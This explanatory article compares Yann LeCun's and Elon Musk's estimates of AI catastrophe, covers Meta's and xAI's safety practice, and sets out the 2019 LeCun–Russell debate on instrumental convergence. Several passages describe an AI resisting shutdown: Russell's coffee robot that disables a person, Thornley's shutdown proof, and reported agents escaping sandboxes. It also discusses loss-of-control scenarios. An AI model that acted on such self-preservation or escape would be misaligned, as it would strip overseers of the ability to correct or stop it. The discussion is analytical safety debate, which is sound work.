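# Yann LeCun's and Elon Musk's estimates of AI catastrophe, and the safety practice of Meta and xAI

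## The two men, their companies and the idea of a stated risk estimate

Yann LeCun and Elon Musk, two of the best-known figures in artificial intelligence (AI), disagree publicly about whether the technology could destroy humanity or take control of it. LeCun, a French computer scientist who was chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook, until the end of 2025, considers the danger close to nil. Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, has put the chance of catastrophe as high as about 20 percent. Meta and xAI both build large AI models and have made public promises about safety, so one can compare the two men's statements about the danger with the companies' actions. The comparison is complicated because LeCun never ran Meta and no longer works there, and because a percentage for "catastrophe" can mean several things.

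### LeCun and Meta

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They won it for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind the current AI boom. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

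LeCun joined Meta in 2013. By his own count in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*, he spent five years as founding director of FAIR, the company's AI research laboratory, and seven as chief AI scientist. For part of that time he reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. In 2025 a restructuring moved him under Alexandr Wang, the new head of Meta's AI work. Storyboard18 reported that observers saw this, along with layoffs that fell heavily on FAIR, as a sign that the laboratory had become less important. By then Meta had created a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-4, its chief scientist, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

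On 19 November 2025 LeCun announced in a Facebook post, quoted by Channels TV (2025), that he would leave Meta at the end of the year to start a company. Meta planned to partner with the new company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). The company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, aims to build world models, which are learned models that predict how a situation will change if a given action is taken. Within a month of the announcement, LeCun was in fundraising talks that would value the company at roughly $3.5 billion (Smith, 2025). He is its executive chairman. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports from a conference talk that he regards large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, as a dead end.

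Meta's position is therefore separate from LeCun's. Since the start of 2026, he has not spoken for Meta or been responsible for its actions. Even before then, his views were a weaker guide to the company's than his title suggests. Meta kept building large language models while LeCun, its chief AI scientist, argued publicly that such models were not enough for real intelligence. If the company did not follow him on which technology to build, where his authority was greatest, it may not have followed him on risk either.

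### Musk and xAI

Musk has a much firmer hold on his company. He co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with Sam Altman, and later fought Altman in court and lost. His own company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. In February 2026 SpaceX, which Musk also owned, bought xAI (Tamsut, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, 2026). In May he said that xAI would stop operating as a separate company and become SpaceX's AI business (ProPakistani, *Elon Musk's xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI*, 2026). It took the name SpaceXAI on 6 July (Engadget, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026).

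Musk holds more than 80 percent of the voting shares in SpaceX, according to *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, a July 2026 interview in The Economist. He can order xAI to correct any weakness in its safeguards, whereas LeCun could only advise Meta.

The two men are also competitors. In June 2026 LeCun called xAI a "failure" while he was raising $1 billion for his own venture (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and whose chief executive often warns about AI, agreed to pay Musk's SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. LeCun gains if investors come to see language models as a dead end, while Musk gains if they keep paying for them. These interests are a reason to look at the men's arguments rather than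 their reputations, though they don't show that either man is wrong about the risk.

### What p(doom) measures

People in the field usually express the danger as p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" generally covers human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and that there is no standard method for calculating the figure. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so the number rests on theoretical argument and personal judgement. Hinton has given a figure of 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN that anybody who offers such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. LeCun agrees with him at least that such estimates are guesses.

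*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds a risk estimate from four component probabilities, which can show where two people disagree. According to the paper, no known study has asked experts for those four numbers, so for now they are also guesses.

A stated estimate is a probability, or a comparison standing in for one, that a person gives in public for an AI catastrophe. Musk states percentages, while LeCun has called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as quoted by Axios. Two such estimates can differ widely even when the speakers believe exactly the same things about AI, because they may have different events or time spans in mind, or only one may assume that somebody builds superhuman AI.

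A risk estimate can refer to any of several events. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), extinction means the disappearance of all living humans, so a catastrophe that leaves a small surviving population does not count. Irreversible collapse means that civilisation permanently loses the capacity to recover. Disempowerment means that people permanently lose any meaningful influence and the means of regaining it, though they may all still be alive. Takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against human wishes, can end in extinction or disempowerment. Loss of control is broader than takeover because people may become unable to direct or stop an AI system that never sought power. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reserves the term "strict" loss of control for harm that nobody can contain, above all human extinction, and calls less absolute cases "bounded".

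A broad event is at least as probable as any narrower event it includes. One person can therefore consistently give a 3 percent chance of extinction and a 15 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and a newspaper might print either number as that person's p(doom). Estimates also depend on which causes they count. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI (AI whose goals are not the ones its makers wanted) kills or disempowers everyone, and perhaps an 8 percent chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Quoting only the 2.6 percent would make the writer seem less worried than the combined estimate, which passes 10 percent if the two do not overlap.

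A risk estimate also has to specify a time period. In September 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 the mean estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent. The different time periods cannot explain this gap, because anything that happens within ten years also happens before 2100, so the estimate for the longer period should be at least as high. One person could believe both estimates if they were 5 percent for the decade and 10 percent for the period to 2100.

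The assumption about superhuman AI is the easiest to miss. If only superhuman AI could cause the catastrophe, then

P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe, if someone builds it).

Suppose that Anna and Ben both think there is a 50 percent chance that someone builds superhuman AI this century, and a 30 percent chance that humanity dies out if someone does. A reporter asks Anna how dangerous superhuman AI would be, and she answers 30 percent. Another reporter asks Ben how likely AI is to wipe out humanity this century, and he answers 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 15 percent. Anyone comparing the two reported figures would think that Anna and Ben disagree by a factor of two, although they agree on both probabilities.

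Some of the most alarming claims in the debate have this conditional form. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is criticized in the LessWrong essay, think everyone will almost certainly die if superintelligent AI is built. A reader who accepted their argument but expected governments to ban the technology in time could still give a low p(doom). The formula also omits catastrophes that people might cause with AI well short of superhuman, for example by using it to make a biological weapon.

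For these reasons, one cannot directly combine estimates that rest on different conditions, time spans or endpoints, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns. This matters particularly for LeCun. Because he thinks language models will not lead to human-level AI, a low figure from him might reflect doubt that anyone will soon build a dangerous system, or confidence that such a system would be safe. Only his arguments can show how much weight he puts on each.

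### What counts as safety practice

A company's safety practice is what it does to find and limit the dangers of its models, regardless of how likely its leaders say a catastrophe is. The central document is usually a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. A threshold might be that a model gives a person with no training serious help in making a biological weapon. The company tests for that capability before release, and if the model reaches the threshold, it adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, and checks whether they work. If they do not, the company does not release the model.

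Each of these steps leaves room for evasion. A company can word a threshold so loosely that no test result would breach it, run tests that reveal only part of what the model can do, or leave unstated what it will do after a bad result. Having a framework therefore proves little by itself, and its value depends mostly on how specific it is.

A company's own staff usually run the tests before release. These often include red-teaming, where people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The company then publishes a model card (some companies call it a system card) with the model, describing its tests and their results, its risks and its safeguards. Without a card, outsiders can't easily tell whether the tests took place. Outside testing goes further because the company is not the only one assessing its model. For example, IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic has given six employees of METR,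 an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its internal tools and systems, though specified confidential information can be redacted.

Two public agreements provide standards for judging the companies' safety practice. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations, including Meta and xAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. According to the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each promised to assess its models before releasing them, to publicly report their capabilities and limits, and to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds before the next summit, in France. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

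That last promise is strong on paper, but the commitments are voluntary, the companies choose their own thresholds (with input from "trusted actors", including governments where appropriate), and they may withhold details that are too commercially sensitive. Four large developers had made a similar promise at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, agreeing to let outsiders test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

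The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies that sign and follow it get a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

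A company that declines to sign must still prove that it complies with the Act by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal in July 2025 (Euronews, 2025), when LeCun was still the company's chief AI scientist.

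## What LeCun and Musk have said, and how far apart they are

The commonly quoted p(doom) figures are under 0.01 percent for LeCun and 10 to 20 percent for Musk. Musk has given his figure more than once, but someone else probably produced LeCun's by turning one of his comparisons into a percentage. The two men have also been talking about different events, so the figures alone are a poor measure of how far apart they are.

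### LeCun's statements

LeCun made his best-known remark at a Meta press event in Paris in June 2023, when he called the danger "preposterously ridiculous". Reporters disagreed about which danger he meant. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) applied the phrase to the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity. *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown* (Mogg), which drew on LeCun's remarks to the BBC at the event, applied it to the idea of a superintelligent AI escaping human control. Mogg's version is the bolder claim, because it dismisses even a loss of control that everyone survives.

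The Paris remarks also help explain why his estimate is so low. According to Taylor, LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. So he thinks someone will almost certainly build superhuman AI eventually, and he considers the long-run risk low only because he thinks catastrophe would be very unlikely even then. In the near term, he has a second reason to consider the risk low, which is that he doubts anyone will build such an AI soon.

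In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal asked LeCun whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, and he called the idea "complete B.S.", TechSpot reported. It is unclear from his answer whether he was rejecting the claim that AI will become that smart or the claim that it would then be dangerous, though he went on to repeat his doubts about language models.

LeCun's tone was no softer in 2026. In May, he called extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive" and said they were making some high-school students depressed, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). In September, Axios reported that he had compared AI doom with a nuclear holocaust.

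LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini's interview with him in Fortune, published on 1 October. The headline says he has "zero concerns" about human extinction, but the article uses that phrase for his view of recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. These include the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Neither phrase implies that he puts the probability of extinction at zero, since a person can be unworried about a one-in-a-thousand risk.

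On 12 October LeCun told a press event in Seoul that AI taking over the world was science fiction, according to Park (박, 2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule over people because AI improves gradually in many fields. The first reason applies only to today's systems, and the second rules out a sudden takeover but not a slow one, although he dismissed AI takeover in general.

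### Musk's statements

At the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, in March 2024, Musk said that he agreed with Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent. TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* describes this as the chance of AI killing off humankind.

In October 2024 he gave the same range for a much vaguer event. He told an investment conference in Riyadh that AI was "most likely going to be great", but that there was a chance of perhaps 10 to 20 percent "that it goes bad". *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that he also called AI "a significant existential threat" there, which suggests that he meant extinction. But "goes bad" could equally cover a dictatorship that runs on AI, or a war that leaves survivors. On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025 he was more specific and put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent.

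Only one of Musk's estimates comes with a time span. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) reports that Musk said on the podcast of Ted Cruz, a US senator, that AI might annihilate humanity in the next "5 to 10 years". Cruz retold the conversation on television in September 2026 and gave the probability as 10 to 20 percent. The date of the podcast is uncertain. TMZ puts it in January, while IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* dates an estimate of 10 to 20 percent to March 2025 and does not name the occasion. Both may well refer to the same conversation. The date makes little difference, since the period Musk described would end around 2035 or 2036 in either case.

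In July 2025 Musk again said that AI would "most likely" be good for mankind, and added that he would want to be alive to see it even if it turned out badly (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

A year later The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked him about the figure. IBTimes UK reported that he repeated it, but the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) shows that in that exchange he neither confirmed nor withdrew it. Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had once given a 10 to 20 percent chance of killer robots wiping out humanity, and asked whether he had changed his view. He replied that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to look on the bright side. When she asked again whether he still believed in 10 to 20 percent, he answered that in the long run everyone is dead and began to talk about the heat death of the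 universe. The Economist left the number out of its own article on the interview. Musk's last clear percentage is therefore the one he gave Cruz.

| Date | Speaker | Words or estimate | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | LeCun | "preposterously ridiculous" | A grave threat to humanity, or superintelligent AI escaping control | Taylor; Mogg |
| March 2024 | Musk | 10 to 20 percent | AI killing off humankind | TweakTown |
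| October 2024 | LeCun | "complete B.S." | AI becoming smart enough to threaten humanity | TechSpot |
| October 2024 | Musk | 10 to 20 percent | AI "goes bad" | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| February 2025 | Musk | 20 percent | Annihilation | Joe Rogan's podcast |
| March 2025 or January 2026 | Musk | 10 to 20 percent | AI wiping out humanity, in 5 to 10 years | TMZ |
| May 2026 | LeCun | "extremely destructive", and wrong | Fears of extinction | Axios |
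| July 2026 | Musk | "not zero" | Risk from AI and robots, in reply to a question about extinction | *Elon Musk on AI* |
| July 2026 | Musk | "unlikely" | Humans still being in charge in ten years | *Elon Musk on AI* |
| September 2026 | LeCun | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom), not further defined | Axios |
| 1 October 2026 | LeCun | Not worried "at all" | AI wiping out humanity | Forlini |
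| 12 October 2026 | LeCun | Science fiction | AI taking over the world | Park (박) |

### Where "under 0.01 percent" comes from

None of LeCun's statements in the table contains a percentage. The figure of under 0.01 percent appears in TechRadar's April 2024 article *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, which adds that this makes doom less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, has the very similar note "less likely than an asteroid" beside LeCun's name in its list of p(doom) estimates.

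The most likely explanation is that LeCun once compared AI doom to an asteroid strike and someone compiling a list turned the comparison into a number. That would fit his later remark that any guess at p(doom) is a wild one. Without the original remark, this remains an inference, and he may have given a figure on an occasion neither page describes.

If somebody did convert the comparison, they did it loosely. An asteroid on the scale of the one that killed the dinosaurs, 66 million years ago, strikes the Earth roughly once in 100 million years. The chance of one in any given century is therefore

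100 ÷ 100,000,000 = 1 in 1,000,000, or 0.0001 percent.

If LeCun meant his asteroid comparison literally, and had in mind an asteroid that would wipe out humanity, he was putting the chance of AI doom this century below one in a million. The published figure of 0.01 percent is more than a hundred times higher.

LeCun may have had a smaller asteroid in mind. One about a kilometre across could ruin harvests around the world, though it would probably not kill everyone. An asteroid that size hits Earth about once in 500,000 years. The chance per century is therefore 1 in 5,000, or 0.02 percent, which is twice the published figure. The result varies by a factor of 200 with the size of the asteroid, and it also depends on whether LeCun was thinking of a century or a single year. He was almost certainly not calculating a probability, because people who compare a danger to an asteroid strike usually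 mean that it is too small to think about.

The nuclear comparison allows for a much higher number. If the chance of a nuclear holocaust this century were 5 percent, an AI risk of 0.5 percent would be ten times smaller, which most people would call "a lot less likely", yet it would be 50 times the 0.01 percent given on the lists. The two comparisons are consistent because each sets only an upper limit, but they don't settle how far apart LeCun and Musk are. Musk's 10 to 20 percent is 20 to 40 times as high as 0.5 percent, 1,000 to 2,000 times as high as 0.01 percent, and at least 100,000 times as high as the risk from a dinosaur-killing asteroid. LeCun's statements don't support an estimate more exact than "near zero".

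### Is either man an outlier?

Musk's estimate is typical of leaders in the field who give one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, according to Axios. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that he gave the upper figure in 2025, as the chance that things go "really, really badly". Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within three decades, according to *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026).

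Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, told Royle that the chance of AI wiping out the human race is "not zero" and that anything more exact would be guessing. Her answer fits a chance of one in a million or one in two, which makes the laboratory's position harder to determine. Musk used the same words to The Economist, and someone who had heard only that interview could not have distinguished his estimate from hers.

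Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, is at the far end of the range, putting the chance of doom at 99.999999 percent. In 2024, TechRadar and TweakTown both contrasted Musk's view with his, and Musk's was the more optimistic.

In surveys, the typical expert's estimate is somewhat lower than Musk's. PauseAI gives medians of 5 to 10 percent for machine-learning researchers in 2023, depending on how the survey worded the question. Musk's range of 10 to 20 percent is at most four times those medians, and the wording alone can account for a factor of two. PauseAI also cites a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events, in which experts gave a 3 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI and a 12 percent chance of a lesser AI catastrophe. Musk's estimate is about the same as these experts' if by "goes bad" he means any catastrophe,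 but three to seven times theirs if he means extinction.

Musk looks more alarmed once the time span is taken into account. If Hinton's risk is the same in each of the three decades, his 10 to 20 percent is about 3.5 to 7 percent per decade. Musk told Cruz 10 to 20 percent for a decade or less, which is nearly three times the rate. He may not have chosen the period carefully, and he has not repeated it in his other statements. If he meant it, his estimate is near the top of the normal range rather than in the middle.

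Musk's and Hinton's estimates of 10 to 20 percent do not independently confirm each other, because Musk took his range from Hinton. In 2024 Hinton gave his own view of the risk as "more than 50 percent", in a remark that If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes. He gives the lower range after allowing for the opinions of people who disagree with him.

LeCun's estimate is an outlier among these on any reading of his words. If it is 0.01 percent, it is 300 times lower than the experts' 3 percent and 500 times lower than the lowest of the researchers' medians. PauseAI's list also places him below the superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, who were less worried than the experts in the same study.

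LeCun's view is more common outside the field. At a Yale summit in June 2023, researchers polled 119 chief executives, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. Taylor reports that 42 percent believed AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years, while 58 percent said that this could never happen and that they were "not worried". LeCun would have been in the majority. Most of these executives had no special knowledge of AI, so their agreement is weak support for him, but it shows that his view was common outside the laboratories.

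Collections of p(doom) estimates may also make LeCun's view look rarer than it is. People who consider the danger negligible have little reason to work out a probability for it, and people compiling lists have little reason to ask them. This would not explain the survey results, because researchers in the surveys did not have to volunteer a figure. Being far from the other estimates does not make LeCun wrong, particularly when those estimates rest partly on one another. But he needs better arguments than Musk does to persuade someone who starts from the typical expert's view.

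### Extinction and loss of control

The percentages in circulation are mostly about extinction, but LeCun and Musk differ more on other questions. In *Elon Musk on AI*, Musk guesses that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. When Minton Beddoes asked whether humans would be in control in ten years, Musk called it "unlikely" and compared people to chimpanzees, who could hardly expect to be in charge of a far more intelligent species. He still thinks the most likely outcome is an "age of amazing abundance", provided there is no world war.

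Together, these answers imply that Musk thinks humans will more likely than not lose control to AI, and that this would usually turn out well. Suppose, for illustration, that he gives a 70 percent chance that humans are no longer in charge in 2036 and a 15 percent chance that AI has killed everyone by then. That leaves a 55 percent chance that machines are in charge and people are alive and rich. If doom includes permanent disempowerment, Musk's p(doom) would be above 50 percent, provided he thinks the loss of control would last. He has never given such a figure, and he would presumably object to calling abundance doom.

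It might not be a takeover either, since Musk's remarks are consistent with people willingly handing over control because the machines run things better.

LeCun rejects the whole scenario. According to Mogg, he said in 2023 that a superintelligent AI escaping human control is "not the way anything works in the world", since even a very advanced system would run in a data centre with an off switch. The two men are 10 to 20 percentage points apart on extinction and at least 50 points apart on control. LeCun expects people to stay in charge of machines smarter than themselves, while Musk expects them to lose control within a decade.

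On other points they agree more than their reputations suggest. Both think machines will become more intelligent than people, although LeCun said in 2023 that this would take years if not decades. Both also expect AI to do a great deal of good. LeCun predicted "a new renaissance for humanity", according to Mogg, and Musk's prediction of abundance is similar.

They also talk very differently about stopping AI. LeCun argued in Paris that if developers realise a system is unsafe, "you just don't build it". Musk told Minton Beddoes that he saw no way to halt the momentum of AI and robots, and that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it". The two remarks do not strictly conflict, because LeCun was talking about a single system and Musk about the whole industry. A developer might be able to switch off its own model even if nobody could stop all the others. But LeCun's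 argument is much less reassuring if Musk is right about the momentum, because a company that declined to build a dangerous system would leave it for a competitor to build.

### How little the estimates have moved

By September 2026, according to Axios, the world behind the p(doom) estimates had changed dramatically in just a year, but neither man's estimate had changed with it. Musk gave 10 to 20 percent in March and October 2024, 20 percent in February 2025, and 10 to 20 percent again when he spoke to Cruz. LeCun was as dismissive in Seoul in 2026 as he had been in Paris in 2023.

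LeCun is at least consistent. He told Forlini that the agents in the recent incidents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. If he is right, the incidents show mistakes by engineers at AI companies and give him no reason to raise his estimate of takeover. The weakness of this position is that he could explain almost any incident this way, since one can nearly always find a human mistake behind a failure.

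Musk's unchanged estimate is stranger, because his forecast of AI's progress did change. In Riyadh in October 2024, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he predicted that AI would be able to do anything a human can within a year or two, and would match all humans combined about three years after that, in 2028 or 2029. By July 2026 he expected AI to pass the sum of human intelligence in about five years, or around 2031, two or three years later than he had first predicted. A later date should lower the risk for any fixed period unless something else raises it, and Musk did not mention anything else. His range may be too wide to show a change, since his estimate could double from 10 to 20 percent and still fall within it.

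Musk's opinion about what to do did change. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI systems, according to Taylor. By July 2026 his philosophy was "Let's enjoy the ride". He explained the change by saying that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to, and did not say that the danger had become smaller.

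## LeCun's argument that intelligent machines will not want to dominate

LeCun thinks that a machine far more intelligent than people would still have no wish to rule them. People expect it to seize power, in his view, because ambitious humans do, and they forget where human ambition comes from. In Paris in 2023 he called the fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines", as Mogg reported. He had made the case at greater length in September 2019 in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

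1. The wish to dominate others comes from evolution. Humans have it because they descend from social primates, among whom dominance helped individuals to reproduce.
2. The wish is separate from intelligence, which supplies the means of reaching a goal and not the goal itself.
3. Machines did not evolve, so they have only the drives that people build into them.
4. Therefore machines will not start to seek power as they become more intelligent.

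Zador and LeCun's argument is only about whether AI would take over. They expect people to use AI as a weapon, and they allow that armies of superintelligent robots might one day fight a third world war, but they argue that the robots would remain under human command. The argument matters most for the long run, when LeCun expects machines to be more intelligent than people.

### The evidence from animals and politicians

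LeCun's favourite example is the orangutan. He told The Hub, a Canadian news site, in June 2023 that humans form relationships of dominance and submission because they are a social species with a hierarchy. He said baboons and chimpanzees do the same, while orangutans, which live mostly alone, have no desire to dominate. Zador and LeCun add female Asian elephants, which live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans and elephants are among the most intelligent animals, so intelligence can evidently exist without much desire for power.

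Some facts in their article fit the argument less well. Male elephants frequently fight for dominance. Orangutans are solitary, yet the males occasionally fight over females, so social life can't be the whole explanation. In both species, the fighting males are competing for something scarce. Zador and LeCun connect the behaviour with testosterone, which machines lack, but testosterone only explains how a male's body produces the aggression. Evolution favoured the aggression because of the competition. A machine without hormones could still compete with people for electricity or for control of its own off switch.

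LeCun points to politics as evidence that the wish for power is separate from intelligence. "It's not the smartest among us that want to be the leaders generally," he told The Hub, and he said that international politics offered plenty of examples. This may well be true, but it compares people with one another, and people differ far less in intelligence from each other than they do from chimpanzees. Humans, the more intelligent species, control what happens to chimpanzees. LeCun's observation is also only about who wants power, while a takeover depends just as much on who is able to get it.

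Many of the people who fear AI accept premise 2. They hold a similar view, the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. On this view, intelligence brings neither a wish to dominate nor kindness. LeCun's conclusion therefore depends mainly on premise 3, about where a machine's goals come from.

Evolution gave animals a survival instinct and AI did not evolve, but the article's reasoning rules out only one source of such an instinct. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who campaigns on AI risk, described another possible source to The Hub when he said that developers had taught AI to manipulate people by letting it read everything people have written on the internet. Critics of LeCun usually raise a different objection, which assumes no human influence on the machine beyond giving it an ordinary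 task.

### The robot that fetches coffee

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give a capable agent the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, explains it with a robot that fetches coffee. He put the example to LeCun in a 2019 Facebook discussion of the Scientific American article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves that discussion.

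Russell describes the robot's situation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions and receives rewards that depend on the results. The robot receives a reward of 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 otherwise. It places no value on survival, power or anything else. There is a probability p that a person nearby will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

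If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected reward is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p.

If the robot presses the button, nobody can stop it, and its expected reward is 1. That is greater than 1 − p whenever p is above zero, so the best plan in those cases always includes pressing the button. Even with only a 1 percent chance of being switched off, the robot disables the person to raise its expected reward from 0.99 to 1.

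This robot resists shutdown only because it can't deliver coffee while switched off. Nobody gave it a survival instinct or a wish to dominate. If premise 3 means that a machine will show no dominating behaviour unless somebody deliberately builds in a drive to dominate, the robot is a counterexample.

Russell calls the result a simple mathematical observation, and he is right about the robot he defines, but real machines may differ from it. If pressing the button also carries a penalty of c coffees, pressing is worth 1 − c, and the robot does it only if c is smaller than p. Zador in effect replied to Russell that c would be large because people would retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. LeCun in effect replied that designers would make c large on purpose by adding a safeguard term to the objective. A penalty of more than 1 coffee for harming a person would be enough, since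 p cannot exceed 1.

Such a penalty covers only the behaviour its designer thought of. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. The force field harms no one, so a penalty for harming people does not apply, and the robot again prefers a reward of 1 to one of 1 − p. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that such exceptions are too numerous to write each one into an objective.

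The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general version, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines. Thornley's agent can leave a shutdown button alone, press it or prevent anyone from pressing it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen while it is running to what it expects after a shutdown, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button. The proof needs six assumptions, including that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. LeCun's safeguard terms would violate that assumption. A robot with a large enough penalty for any kind of tampering would leave the switch alone, even if that meant not getting the coffee. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when asked.

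The mathematics therefore shows that a machine with a single fixed goal will resist shutdown unless people add something to prevent it, but it does not show that every capable machine will resist. LeCun and Russell disagree about how hard this is to prevent.

### The 2019 exchange

Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun how he would answer Russell. LeCun replied that he understood instrumental convergence but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He said that leaving out safeguards would be like building a car without brakes.

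He also replied that once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no reason to stay on, and anyone can turn it off. That is true of a single errand, but Elliot Olds, who had opened the discussion, was asking about an open-ended goal, making as much money as possible on the stock market. LeCun said that anyone who built such a system would need to be able to add new terms to its objective when it behaved badly. But this works only if the machine already lets people correct it, and a robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has the same reason to prevent a change of objective as to prevent a shutdown, since either could mean less coffee.

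LeCun also argued that a machine, however intelligent, would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to stop it would win if it had similar computing power. Bengio thought Russell would probably answer that the defending machines would have weapons and might also have the wrong goals.

LeCun's most interesting reply was that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". He offered the orangutan as evidence, since it would presumably benefit from dominating others but does not do so. He is partly right about the coffee robot. If the chance that someone will switch it off is p, avoiding shutdown is worth p coffees to it. When p is one in a thousand, a small competing consideration would outweigh the subgoal. But when a person is already walking towards the switch, which is when people most need it to work, p is close to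 1 and avoiding shutdown is worth almost as much as the coffee.

Russell cited LeCun's own employer, Facebook, as a counterexample to LeCun's confidence in designers. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion, which he saw as an example of people correcting an objective. Russell replied that the company had put the wrong objective into an extremely powerful system, which LeCun had said only stupid people would do. LeCun found the story unremarkable because, in his view, all institutions discover bad side effects and then fix them.

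By this stage the disagreement had narrowed. LeCun now accepted that nobody can foresee all the effects of an objective, and he insisted only that people must be able to update it. The Facebook case supports him on that, since the company did make the change. It is weaker evidence about more powerful systems because, as Bengio pointed out, their mistakes do more harm and leave people less time to react.

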